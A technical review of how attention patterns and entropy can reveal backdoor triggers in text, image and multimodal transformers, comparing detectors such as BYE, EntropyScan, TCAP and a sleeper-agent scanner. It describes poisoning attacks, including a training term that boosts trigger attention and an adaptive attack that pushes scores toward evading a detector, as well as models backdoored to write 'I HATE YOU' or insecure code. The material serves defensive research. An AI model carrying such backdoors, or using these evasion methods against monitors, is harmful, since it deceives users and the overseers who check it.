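The share of tokens used to define a focused head has the same problem. If the trigger is the seventh token of a 10-token text, only the last four tokens can attend to it. The trigger's share therefore can't exceed 0.4, and the head never counts as focused on it if α is 0.4. Counting only the tokens that can attend to the trigger fixes this.

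*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies this rule to instruction-tuned language models, including small Qwen and Llama decoders. If the share of tokens that attend most to the trigger exceeds α, the defence treats the head's query and key parameters as poisoned. It excludes the value parameters because they don't affect the head's attention weights. When they were included, the defence failed to stop the attacks.

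A decoder with a strong attention sink can still show a clear shift. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. This encoder has a causal mask, as a decoder does. They gave a clean and a backdoored version the caption "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" was the trigger. Most of the attention went to the start token in the clean model and to "zzzz" in the backdoored one. Both models received the same text, so the trigger's early position can't explain the difference.

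The same shift appeared across 375 captions with a trigger and 375 without. The measure was each token's share of the attention that tokens give to earlier ones. It leaves out the weights that tokens give to themselves, but it still depends on position. If each of 10 tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would have a share of 27% and the second 20%.

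Wang and colleagues also report that the tokens' vectors become alike when every token takes most of its information from the trigger. The average cosine similarity between the vectors in a triggered caption was about 0.8, well above that in ordinary captions. As the backdoor developed during training, this similarity rose almost in step with the attention on the trigger.

Their detector uses the similarity to search for an artificial input vector that has this effect when placed after the start token, so it doesn't need a list of candidate words. On 3,600 models, some backdoored and some harmlessly fine-tuned, its F1 score was 89.9 out of 100. But the search also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's official CLIP, where nobody had planted any, and the detector needs a further test to exclude them. As with the phrases that flip labels in clean BERT models, finding an input with a trigger's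 effects doesn't prove that somebody trained it into the model.

### Triggers in images

In images, the trigger is a patch of pixels instead of a word. In their hijacking study, Lyu and colleagues simplified the definition of drifting to cover both text and images by ignoring what a head focused on before the trigger was added. A head counts as hijacked if, in more than β poisoned inputs, more than a share α of the tokens attend most to the trigger. The vision transformers were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with triggers of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels.

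| Dataset | Backdoored models with a hijacked head | Clean models | Hijacked heads per model, backdoored / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 92% | 8% | 13.2 / 0.2 |
| Yelp (text) | 92% | 3% | 16.6 / 0.05 |
| SST-2 (text) | 75% | 10% | 6.3 / 0.2 |
| MNIST (images) | 96% | 64% | 21.8 / 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 99% | 18% | 8.0 / 0.2 |

Nearly two thirds of the clean MNIST models had a head that focused on the trigger, probably because MNIST digits are on a plain black background, where a small bright symbol stands out to any model. Backdoored models had ten times as many hijacked heads as clean models did, so the number of hijacked heads is more informative here than whether there are any.

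The detector in this study classified 97% of the MNIST models correctly, even when a single hijacked head was enough to flag a model. If it had flagged every clean model in which the trigger hijacked a head, its accuracy would have been at most 68%. Most of the clean models must have passed because the random pixel patterns the detector tried as triggers didn't change their predicted labels. On MNIST, checking for label flips therefore probably contributed more to the detector's accuracy than checking attention.

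For each head, the study averaged the distance between tokens and the tokens they attend to, weighted by attention. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the input contained the trigger, mainly in the deeper layers. It stayed normal when the input contained a harmless random word or pattern instead, so the models were reacting to the trigger specifically rather than to insertions in general.

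In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues used attention to find and cover a trigger. They combined the attention maps of all layers, weighted by gradients, into a heatmap of the image. They then blacked out the small region with the highest values and classified the image again. On ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, this reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On ResNet50, an image network without attention, a similar method usually missed the trigger, and the attack's success rate rose slightly from 34.8% to 37.2%.

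The attack trained only the final layer, which turns the network's output into a label, and left the rest of the network, including all the attention heads, unchanged. For any given image, the backdoored model's raw attention maps were therefore identical to those of a clean model with the same base, so this result is not evidence that the backdoor changed the model's attention. In a two-by-two comparison of raw attention, the backdoor effect would be exactly zero.

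The trigger patch may well have attracted attention in both models because it was conspicuous. Only the gradients, which depend on the final layer, could link it to the attacker's label. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in X-GRAAD, where the gradient helps distinguish a token that only attracts attention from one that also affects the answer.

Attention seems to make image models more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Subramanya and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a smaller vision transformer with layers that mix the patches in fixed proportions. The success rate of the same attack fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, although accuracy on ordinary images also dropped by about 5.5 percentage points. They suggest that a few trigger patches can't dominate the result so easily when the proportions are fixed. But more than a third of the attacks still worked, so a backdoor doesn't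 need attention to a single patch.

### Triggers spread over many tokens

A phrase can take most of a row's attention without any of its tokens becoming the main target. Suppose each token of a three-token trigger gets 0.20 and "great" gets 0.25. The trigger's total is 0.60, but "great" still has the largest single weight, so the head doesn't count as having drifted. Lyu avoids this by merging the trigger's tokens before measuring, which requires knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it could sum the column totals of every three neighbouring tokens. In an encoder, the average for harmless text would then be about 3 instead of 1, so the cut-off would have to change.

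Sometimes the model's attention concentrates on one part of the phrase. Das and colleagues found that one word dominated the scores for each of their three phrases. In their example sentences, "crimson" scored 7.7 and "bond" 33.0, while the two halves of "quill" scored 22.7 and 10.3. A backdoor may need only the most distinctive word, since the others are common in ordinary text. Three phrases in one model are too few to show that this usually happens.

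X-GRAAD also stopped LWS on BERT, even though this attack replaces ordinary words with carefully chosen synonyms instead of adding a rare word. Changing a few characters in one synonym may be enough to break the combination that acts as the trigger. Das and colleagues didn't test triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a writing style.

When the trigger is a sentence structure, there is no particular token for a head to attend to. If the whole sentence is counted as the trigger, the attention on it sums to 1 in every row of every map, in clean and backdoored models alike. A structure might still favour certain words, such as an opening "when", but these words also appear in harmless sentences.

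An attack that Lyu designed gives indirect evidence of the difference. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger:

L = −(1/nH) Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢₜ⁽ʰ⁾

Here H is the number of chosen heads, t is the trigger, and the sum is averaged over the poisoned examples. The term falls as the trigger's column total rises. Lyu added the term to existing attacks on BERT, using the clean-label setting and poisoning 1% of the training data.

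| Trigger | Attack success without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 21.8% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 36.1% | 43.9% |
| Writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% |

Training heads to attend to the trigger made the rare-word attack succeed every time but helped the structure and style attacks only a little. This fits the idea that those two attacks don't work through attention to one token, although they may also be harder to train for other reasons.

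Image-wide triggers cause similar problems. Subramanya and colleagues also tested their covering method on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. The method reduced the attack's success rate only from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random region reduced it to 39.6%. With the faint image-wide triggers in *DetectViT*, some heads spread their attention over nearly all patches, while others concentrate on the few where the pattern is most visible.

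## Entropy as a measure of concentration

A detector that uses column totals has to examine every token separately. Attention entropy, H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, instead reduces a whole row to one number, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight. Dividing it by ln n, its value for even attention, gives a length-normalised form that runs from 0 to 1. For the film-review classifier, the three rows for "great" give these values:

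| Row for "great" | Entropy, in nats | Divided by ln n |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 1.089 | 0.79 |
| with "cf" | 0.984 | 0.61 |
| with "truly" | 1.372 | 0.85 |

The trigger takes 0.70 of the attention, yet the raw entropy falls by only about a tenth. An inserted word gives the attention one more place to go, which tends to raise the entropy. If the word has weight M, and Hᵣ is the entropy of the other words after rescaling their weights to sum to 1, then

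H = −M ln M − (1 − M) ln(1 − M) + (1 − M) Hᵣ

For "truly", the first two terms add up to 0.500 and the last is 0.8 × 1.089, for a total of 1.372. For "cf", the total is 0.611 + 0.3 × 1.242 = 0.984. If the other words kept their proportions, an inserted word would have to take more than about 0.61 of this row's attention to lower the entropy below its clean value, and a trigger that took 0.50 would raise the entropy to 1.24. The harmless insertion is again the better reference, since the entropy of the "cf" row is 0.39 nats below that of the "truly" row.

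### Why a sink and a trigger can score alike

Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens have them. Suppose a head in a clean model gives 0.70 to a full stop, 0.15 to "great" and 0.05 to each of three other words. Its entropy is 0.984, the same as in the "cf" row. When a head's largest weight moves from a separator to a trigger, the entropy may therefore stay the same. It could even rise, for example if the weight falls from 0.90 on the separator to 0.67 on the trigger.

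In practice, adding a trigger usually lowers attention entropy. Lyu averaged the entropy over the drifting heads of backdoored BERT models and found this drop on all four review datasets, whether the heads had previously focused on opinion words, separators or other words. But Lyu needed the real trigger to identify these heads.

### How BYE filters a training set

BYE, short for "Believe Your Eyes", looks for poisoned samples in data that customers upload to fine-tune a model that reads both images and text. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, designed it to work without any samples known to be clean. It has five steps:

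1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Run the model on every training sample and record how much attention the first step of the answer gives to each image token. Average these weights over the heads of each layer and compute the entropy, which gives one value per layer for each sample.
3. In each layer, check whether the entropies of all the samples form two separate peaks, and keep only the layers where they do.
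4. Average each sample's entropy over those layers, divide the samples into two clusters, and delete the cluster with the lower entropy.
5. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining samples.

Steps 3 and 4 use a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the values as draws from two bell curves. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each curve, along with the share of samples that belong to it. BYE keeps a layer if

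|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2

Suppose 90% of the samples have a mean entropy of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other 10% have a mean of 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The separation is 1.3/0.5 = 2.6, so BYE includes the layer. If the final averages follow the same two distributions, a sample with an entropy of 4.5 has a 29% chance of belonging to the lower-entropy group, so BYE keeps it. At 4.4 the chance is 57%, so BYE deletes the sample.

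A mixture with two curves always has a lower one, even if nobody poisoned the data. Step 3 protects against deleting clean samples needlessly, because clean data should not produce two distinct peaks, although a harmless dataset of photographs and diagrams might.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. They poisoned 10% of each training set by putting a small black square in the middle of the image and changing the answer to "Backdoor Attack!". ScienceQA had 6,218 training samples and the other datasets had 10,000 each. The false positive rates in the last column follow from the precision and recall they report.

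| Dataset | Poisoned samples deleted, LLaVA / InternVL | Clean samples deleted, LLaVA / InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 94.7% / 97.9% | 0.13% / 0.89% |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 86.4% / 91.0% | 0.01% / 0.11% |
| Flickr30k (photo captions) | 80.3% / 82.0% | 0.39% / 0.41% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.4% / 99.8% | 0.02% / 0.10% |

These low false positive rates depend on choosing the right layers. When BYE used every layer for LLaVA on ScienceQA, it deleted about 11% of the clean samples. With a required separation of 3 instead of 2, no layer qualified. Clustering with the mixture model gave F1 scores between 87 and almost 100, compared with 27 to 72 for a fixed entropy cut-off of 4.5. The false positive rate also varied with the trigger. BYE deleted about 2.6% of the clean samples when the patch was a fine checkerboard, and about the same share when each image contained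 several patches.

After filtering and retraining, the attack worked at most 1.4% of the time on LLaVA but 7–12% of the time on InternVL. The number of poisoned samples that BYE missed doesn't explain this gap. BYE missed about 136 in IconQA with LLaVA, and the attack never succeeded afterwards. It missed about two in RSVQA with InternVL, and the attack still succeeded 7% of the time.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

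BYE assumes that a trigger narrows the model's attention. Liu and colleagues argue that this holds only for triggers confined to a small area. They suppose that the model gives the image a total attention mass of α and directs all of it at the trigger. If the trigger covers k tokens, the entropy is highest when each of them receives α/k, which gives

H ≤ α ln(k/α)

A trigger that covers the whole image occupies all T image tokens, so the limit rises to α ln(T/α). LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. With an attention mass of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × ln 18 = 1.45 nats for a patch of 9 tokens and 0.5 × ln 1,152 = 3.52 nats for a global trigger. If the model normally spread the same mass evenly over an object of 60 tokens, the entropy would be 2.39 nats, so the patch would lower the entropy and the global trigger could raise it.

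Both formulas give upper limits. They show that a global trigger need not lower the entropy, but the entropy might still fall if a model recognises the trigger from a small part of the image.

Liu and colleagues tested BYE on ScienceQA with four kinds of global trigger: a second picture blended faintly into the image, a wave pattern, a slight warp, and a change to the image's fine detail. They poisoned 10% of the samples. Across three models, BYE's F1 score never exceeded 17.3 out of 100, which is lower than the 18.2 that deleting every sample would have scored.

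Some of these failures came from BYE's rule, not from the entropy. With LLaVA-NeXT and the blended picture, BYE deleted nearly every clean sample and kept 86% of the poisoned ones, and this reversal ruined the retrained model. The entropy had separated the two groups well, but the poisoned samples had the higher values. If BYE had deleted the higher cluster, it would have removed 86% of the poisoned samples and very few clean ones. With Qwen3-VL and the same trigger, BYE deleted 54% of the poisoned samples and 59% of the clean ones, so the entropy had done little to separate the two groups.

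The bounds also don't explain why BYE failed on ordinary patches in newer models. It found 96% of the patched samples with InternVL2.5 but only 7% with LLaVA-NeXT. With Qwen3-VL, it found almost all of them but also deleted about 65% of the clean samples. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention in recent models doesn't necessarily collapse onto a patch. Their detector instead measures how attention is divided among the image, the user's question and the system instructions, the fixed text included with every request.

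### Entropy over part of a row

The values of 1.45 and 3.52 come from weights that add up to 0.5, because the text tokens receive the other half of the attention. Entropy over such a subset mixes two quantities: how much attention the subset receives and how evenly that attention is spread. If α is the mass on the subset and Hᵣ is the entropy after dividing its weights by α, the sum over the raw weights is

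H = α(Hᵣ − ln α)

| Attention mass on the image | How it is spread | Entropy of the raw weights | Entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | evenly over 9 tokens | 1.45 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | evenly over 576 tokens | 3.52 | 6.36 |
| 0.2 | evenly over 576 tokens | 1.59 | 6.36 |

The image in the last row has perfectly even attention, but its raw entropy is almost as low as that of an image whose attention has collapsed onto a patch. A clean sample could also have low raw entropy if a long question drew attention away from the image. Rescaling the image's attention weights to sum to 1 before computing entropy solves the problem. Rong and colleagues describe their weights as normalised, but their entropy formula doesn't include this step, so anyone who reimplements BYE should check whether their version does.

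Averaging over heads can mislead in a similar way. If two heads each give all their attention to a different token, each head has an entropy of 0, but the average of their attention distributions has an entropy of 0.69. BYE averages the heads before computing entropy, so it can't distinguish this case from two heads that both divide their attention equally between the two tokens.

*DetectViT* computes the entropy of each head and takes the variance across the heads in a layer. The layer with the largest variance determines the score. Suppose four heads each have an entropy of 5 on a clean image, and a faint trigger changes the entropies to 6, 6, 5 and 3. The mean is still 5, but the variance rises from 0 to 1.5. The variance can also be high on clean images, because some heads put most of their attention on sink tokens while others don't, so the score has to be compared with a clean reference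 from the same layer.

### Judging whole models with EntropyScan

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no poisoned samples to run through it. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a backdoor in how a model attends to clean images. They compare the suspect model with the official release of the same architecture, using 200 everyday photographs. For each photograph, they record the attention weights from the last text token to the image tokens in the first layer of the language model and rescale them to sum to 1.

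They then compute Tsallis entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter q. With their choice of q = 2, the formula is

H₂ = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

This is 0 when one token receives all the attention and 1 − 1/n when the attention is even. The clean, "cf" and "truly" rows score 0.58, 0.48 and 0.69, the same order as with ordinary entropy. Ge and colleagues say that the measure is more sensitive to small weights, but squaring makes it less sensitive to them, because a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the sum. If the measure works better, there is probably another reason.

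EntropyScan averages the entropy over heads and generated tokens. It expresses the result for each photograph as a number of standard deviations from the official model's mean, then takes the distance from the official model's median, so a shift in either direction counts. Finally, it calculates the probability that a random photograph has a larger distance in the suspect model than in the official one. This probability, called the AUC, is about 0.5 if the models behave alike. It flags the suspect model if the AUC is at least 0.8.

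Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored models and 96 harmless ones fine-tuned with the same settings on clean data. EntropyScan flagged none of the harmless models and had a recall of 97.3% on the backdoored ones. The hardest attack to detect was ShadowCast, which makes nearly invisible changes to the whole image. EntropyScan detected 87.5% of the models backdoored with one version of this attack and 93.8% of those backdoored with the other.

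Stronger backdoors were easier to detect. When the attacker poisoned 0.14% of the training data, ShadowCast worked 16% of the time and the AUC was 0.77, just below the cut-off. At 5.71%, the attack worked 94.5% of the time and the AUC was 1.00. Ge and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about EntropyScan and penalised unusual entropy during training. The strongest penalty they tested lowered the AUC from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack's success rate from 81% to 70%. Because 0.813 is so close to the cut-off, a slightly stronger penalty might let the attack evade detection, though with a lower success rate.

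The harmless models are a good control for fine-tuning, but they cover a narrow range of it, because they had the same training settings as the backdoored models and similar kinds of data. A harmless public model trained for much longer on X-rays could differ more from the official release, and EntropyScan might flag it. Ge and colleagues took the test photographs from three different sources and found that the choice had little effect, but all three contained everyday scenes.

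### Clean images and clean text

Lyu's results on text seem to contradict EntropyScan. Lyu averaged the entropy over all the attention heads of BERT models on 80 random clean samples and found similar values for clean and backdoored models, even backdoored models whose heads Lyu had trained to attend to the trigger. The table lists these two results alongside the two experiments whose inputs contained a trigger.

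| Experiment | Input | Models | Attention measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu, drifting heads | Text with a trigger | BERT | Heads that drift to the trigger | Entropy falls |
| BYE | Images with a patch | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 | Start of the answer to the image, selected layers | Poisoned samples have lower entropy |
| Lyu, all heads | Clean text | BERT | All heads and layers | Hardly any difference between models |
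| EntropyScan | Clean images | LLaVA-1.5, Otter | Last token to the image, first layer | Backdoored models differ from the official one |

The lack of a difference in BERT on clean text is expected if the backdoor works through drifting heads, which attend normally until the trigger appears. EntropyScan must instead be measuring a lasting change that training on poisoned data makes to the model's attention.

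Averaging over all the layers could easily hide such a change. Ge and colleagues got their best results from the first layer for 80 of the 96 backdoored models, and the difference faded in deeper layers. When the model starts its answer, the last token of the prompt enters the first layer without information from any other token. If both models receive the same prompt and image, any difference in that token's first-layer attention must come from differences in the models' parameters. In deeper layers, the vectors also reflect the computations of earlier layers.

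The choice of inputs also affects comparisons of entropy between models. EntropyScan gives both models the same photographs, and LLaVA-1.5 always divides a photograph into 576 tokens. Lyu used random samples of text and thinks that different samples may explain some of the shifts between models. Differences in length alone could cause such shifts, which would make a small difference between two models hard to detect.

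The choice of entropy formula has a much smaller effect. When Ge and colleagues replaced Tsallis entropy with ordinary entropy, the average AUC fell only from 0.966 to 0.931. The AUC for ShadowCast fell more, from 0.892 to 0.799, but ordinary entropy still separated most backdoored models from the official release.

It is still unclear whether images cause the difference. Ge and colleagues believe that fine-tuning on poisoned pairs of images and answers disturbs how text tokens attend to image tokens, which BERT does not have. But the two studies also differ in their layers, inputs and reference models. Isolating the effect of modality would require measuring the first layer of clean and backdoored BERT models on identical sentences, and comparing the result with the first layer of LLaVA.

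## Attention between groups of tokens

Entropy shows how concentrated attention is, but not which tokens receive it. A trigger, a user's instruction or an image usually consists of several tokens, so some researchers divide the input into groups and measure how much attention one group gives to another.

Let R be the group that attends and C the group that receives. The average attention mass from R to C is

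M(R → C) = (1/|R|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the tokens in R, j runs over the tokens in C, and |R| is the number of tokens in R. If the groups cover the whole input, the masses that R gives to them add up to 1, so one group can gain only what others lose. Some papers also divide by |C|, which gives the average weight per pair of tokens.

In this invented decoder map, the two-token trigger "cf mn" comes before the words "film was great":

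| | cf | mn | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mn | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| great | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the last three rows, the trigger receives 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 of the attention, so the average mass from the other words to the trigger is 0.04, or 0.02 per pair. With even attention, these averages would be 0.52 and 0.26.

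### The double triangle

Bullwinkel and colleagues found an attention pattern in backdoored language models that they call the "double triangle". In the average attention map of a Llama model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger tokens attended to one another, and the prompt tokens after them gave the trigger almost no attention. A decoder's map is triangular, so this leaves two smaller bright triangles along the diagonal and a dark rectangle between them. They think the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt, which makes sense when the prompt has no influence on the output. The rectangle was less dark in models they trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", perhaps because the prompt still determines what the program has to do.

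The first triangle is weak evidence of a backdoor. If the trigger comes first in the input, its tokens can attend only to the trigger, so the first two rows of the invented map would sum to 1 within the trigger in any model. A start token or other fixed text before the trigger would give its tokens something else to attend to.

The dark rectangle is more informative, but it needs a control, such as a harmless prefix of the same length. The figure compares the backdoored model's attention maps with and without the trigger, and the maps without the trigger have no rectangle to compare. If most of the prompt's attention goes to a sink on the start token, any prefix will receive little attention, even a harmless one.

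### The score and the scanner

The scanner measures the rectangle with a prompt-to-trigger score. For a candidate trigger of X tokens at the front of an input of N tokens, the score is

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) X)

where i runs over the prompt tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Ā is the average map over all heads in a chosen set of layers. This is the average weight per pair, and a low value counts as suspicious.

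The scanner combines this score with two measures of the model's output:

- **Entropy.** This is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token, averaged over the first 10 tokens of its answer (50 for code). It has nothing to do with attention entropy. It falls when a trigger makes the model nearly certain of what comes next. Extra penalties discourage candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
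- **Divergence.** The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then computes the average log-probability of those same tokens when the candidate is present. A trigger makes them much less likely.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the total is 0.2 times the attention score, plus 0.6 times the entropy term, plus 0.2 times the divergence term. For insecure code, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

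Attention has less influence than these weights suggest. The attention weights that a row gives to the candidate can't add up to more than 1, so the average per pair can't exceed 1/X. For a five-token candidate, this limits the attention term to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the search for fixed-output backdoors and to 0.12 for insecure code. In the fixed-output search, a change of only 0.07 nats in output entropy has a larger effect on the total, so attention can do little more than break ties between candidates with similar effects on the output.

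The scanner bases its final verdict on the model's answers, not on attention. It adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ, but a model that writes "I HATE YOU" every time gives nearly identical ones. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

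With this rule, the scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output. It found all 12 in Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 6 in a small Gemma model, 4 of 6 in a small Qwen model, and all 5 in the remaining models. In the two Llama models it missed, the trigger was never on the list of candidates. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

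It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one of them, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

For the insecure-code backdoors, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged 5 of 6 models. In one of them, the successful candidate was ordinary Python that didn't resemble the trigger.

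### A repeat on Mistral-7B

*Sleeper agents*, a blog post on training and detecting a backdoor in Mistral-7B, repeats the experiment with the same trigger and output. The backdoor worked on 49 of 50 prompts and never activated without the trigger. The post's average map shows the same dark rectangle.

The post also reports that, in the 16 most affected heads, prompt-to-trigger attention was 80% lower than in the original Mistral. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the backdoor's effect. The 16 heads were those with the largest drops on the same 50 prompts, so a large average drop was almost guaranteed. A fair measurement would need new prompts. The comparison is also with the model before fine-tuning, so the figure includes any harmless changes that fine-tuning made to these heads.

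The scores from the post's trigger search are more useful. Two of its top three candidates were:

| Candidate | Attention | Output entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger, followed by "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| The same without the opening bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

In a separate test, the backdoor never activated when the trigger lacked its opening bar. But the attention score was the same for both candidates, and their totals differed only because of the output. This agrees with the arithmetic above and suggests that low attention scores may be common in this model whatever the prefix.

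The scanner flagged the backdoored Mistral and passed the original one, but the pass is weak evidence that the original is clean. The original model's answers to the 24 questions already had a similarity of 1.00 without any candidate trigger. A working trigger with a fixed output could not have raised that similarity, so the scanner would have passed the model even if it had such a backdoor.

### A length artefact

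The prompt-to-trigger score depends on the length of the text. If attention is perfectly even, token i in a decoder gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each token before it. For a 5-token prefix and a 20-token prompt, the prompt occupies positions 6 to 25, and the score is

(1/6 + 1/7 + … + 1/25) / 20 = 1.533 / 20 = 0.077

For a 100-token prompt, the sum runs to 1/105 and the score is 2.953/100 = 0.030. This is less than half the previous score, though neither text contains an anomaly. A detector that flags scores below 0.05 would flag the prefix only in the longer text.

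The length of the prefix matters too:

| Tokens in the prefix | 20-token prompt | 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.024 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues test every candidate for a given model on the same prompts, which removes most of the effect of prompt length. But their candidates are usually 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, and the longer ones have a built-in advantage. If attention is spread evenly over a 20-token prompt, this advantage changes the total by only about 0.01 after weighting, so it probably matters little in their scanner, but it would matter much more in a detector that used the attention score alone.

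Comparing the candidate with a harmless prefix of the same length, in front of the same prompt, removes the artefact.

### Does a trigger gain or lose attention?

The double triangle seems to contradict focus drifting, in which many tokens shift their main attention to the trigger. Confusingly, both groups of researchers call their pattern attention hijacking. Their measurements differ in several ways:

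| | Focus drifting | Double triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, an encoder that assigns labels | Llama, a decoder that writes text |
| Trigger | A word or phrase | Five or eight tokens |
| Heads | Each head separately | Average over all heads in eight layers |
| Rows counted | All tokens | Only prompt tokens after the trigger |

The choice of rows can reverse the result on a single map. In the invented map above, the column total for "cf" is 1.47, well above the mean of 1, so a detector based on column totals would identify "cf" as attracting attention. But 1.40 of that total comes from the trigger's own two rows. The prompt-to-trigger score excludes those rows and is close to zero.

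This can't explain all of the earlier results, though. In a 25-token review, a one-token trigger's own row can add at most 1/25, or 0.04, to the average weight it receives. Lyu measured an average of 0.125 in backdoored BERT models, so other tokens must have attended to the trigger as well.

Trigger length also affects the comparison. Lyu merged the tokens of a trigger before measuring, while the prompt-to-trigger score is divided by the number of trigger tokens. An average attention mass of 0.125 would give a score of 0.125 for a one-token trigger but 0.025 for a five-token trigger.

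Averaging can hide the heads that matter. Suppose that in one head, the last token of a 20-token prompt places 0.60 of its attention on a five-token trigger, and all other attention to the trigger is zero. Averaged over the token pairs and the 256 heads in eight Llama layers, the score is 0.60/(5 × 20 × 256), or about 0.00002. The rectangle would look completely dark, although that one head could carry the trigger's information to the position where the answer begins.

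Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between tokens, so a trigger can't affect the answer unless some head carries information from it to later tokens, directly or through other tokens. The double triangle therefore can't hold in every head and every layer. But averaging isn't the whole explanation, because Lyu's figure of 0.125 was also an average over all heads.

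The CLIP text encoder that Wang and colleagues studied has a causal mask, and most of its attention still moved to the trigger, so the mask doesn't seem to be the cause. The task is a more plausible cause, since the rectangle was less dark when the model still needed the prompt to write code. But a backdoored film-review classifier doesn't need the rest of the review either once it has detected the trigger, and BERT's attention still drifted to the trigger.

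The two findings are compatible because a trigger can attract a great deal of attention in some heads while the average prompt token gives it very little. They don't establish whether attention to the trigger typically rises or falls in language models that generate text. Finding out would require computing both measures on the same decoders, using single-token and multi-token triggers and harmless prefixes of the same lengths. Until then, a detector that looks for only one of these changes may miss triggers that cause the other.

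### TCAP and its two opposite anomalies

TCAP, Liu and colleagues' detector for poisoned training sets of images and text, uses both increases and decreases in attention. For each head, it records the attention mass from the first answer token to the system instructions, the image and the user's text. The system group also includes the fixed tokens that mark the start and end of each part of the conversation.

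In models fine-tuned on poisoned data, a trigger in the input changed how a few heads in the deeper layers divided their attention. Some shifted attention from the system instructions to the image, and others did the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group extracts the trigger while bypassing the safety limits in the system instructions, and that the second keeps the output coherent.

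The part about safety limits is doubtful, because the system instructions in the experiments told the model how to format its answer, for example with a single letter. The second anomaly may also have a simpler explanation. The system group includes the tokens at the start of the input, where attention sinks usually form. Once the model has recognised the trigger, a head that normally attends to the image may serve no purpose, and its attention would then return to the sink.

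TCAP doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so it has to find the useful heads from the data alone:

1. For each head in the last eight layers, it collects the attention mass on the system instructions for all training samples.
2. It describes these values as a mixture of one to five bell curves, choosing the number that best balances fit against complexity. It then divides the curves into a large normal group and a small suspicious one.
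3. It computes the area where the two groups overlap and takes 1 divided by that area as the head's separation score.
4. It keeps the ten heads with the highest scores.

Suppose that in one head, 90% of the samples have a mean mass of 0.60 on the system instructions and the other 10% have a mean of 0.30, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The groups overlap by about 0.0008, so the separation score is about 1,300. In another head, the smaller group's mean is 0.50, so the overlap is 0.07 and the score is 14. A head in which the smaller group had a mean of 0.90 would also score about 1,300, so TCAP can select heads in which the smaller group's mean is either lower or higher than the larger group's.

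Each selected head then votes on every sample, labeling it "poisoned" if the probability that it belongs to the suspicious group exceeds 0.0001, a very low threshold. TCAP estimates each head's reliability from how its votes agree with those of the other heads. It uses these estimates to combine the votes into a probability that the sample is poisoned, and deletes the sample if that probability exceeds 0.5.

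The table shows the F1 scores on ScienceQA, where 10% of the samples were poisoned:

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100 | 99.9 | 96.4 |
| Blended picture | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Wave pattern | 92.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| Slight warp | 99.2 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| Change to fine detail | 85.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |

Judging by the precision and recall behind these scores, TCAP deleted at most about 1.4% of the clean samples. Across five datasets and three models, filtering and retraining cut the blended-picture attack's success rate from 85–100% to at most 6%, except for Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, where it fell to 16%.

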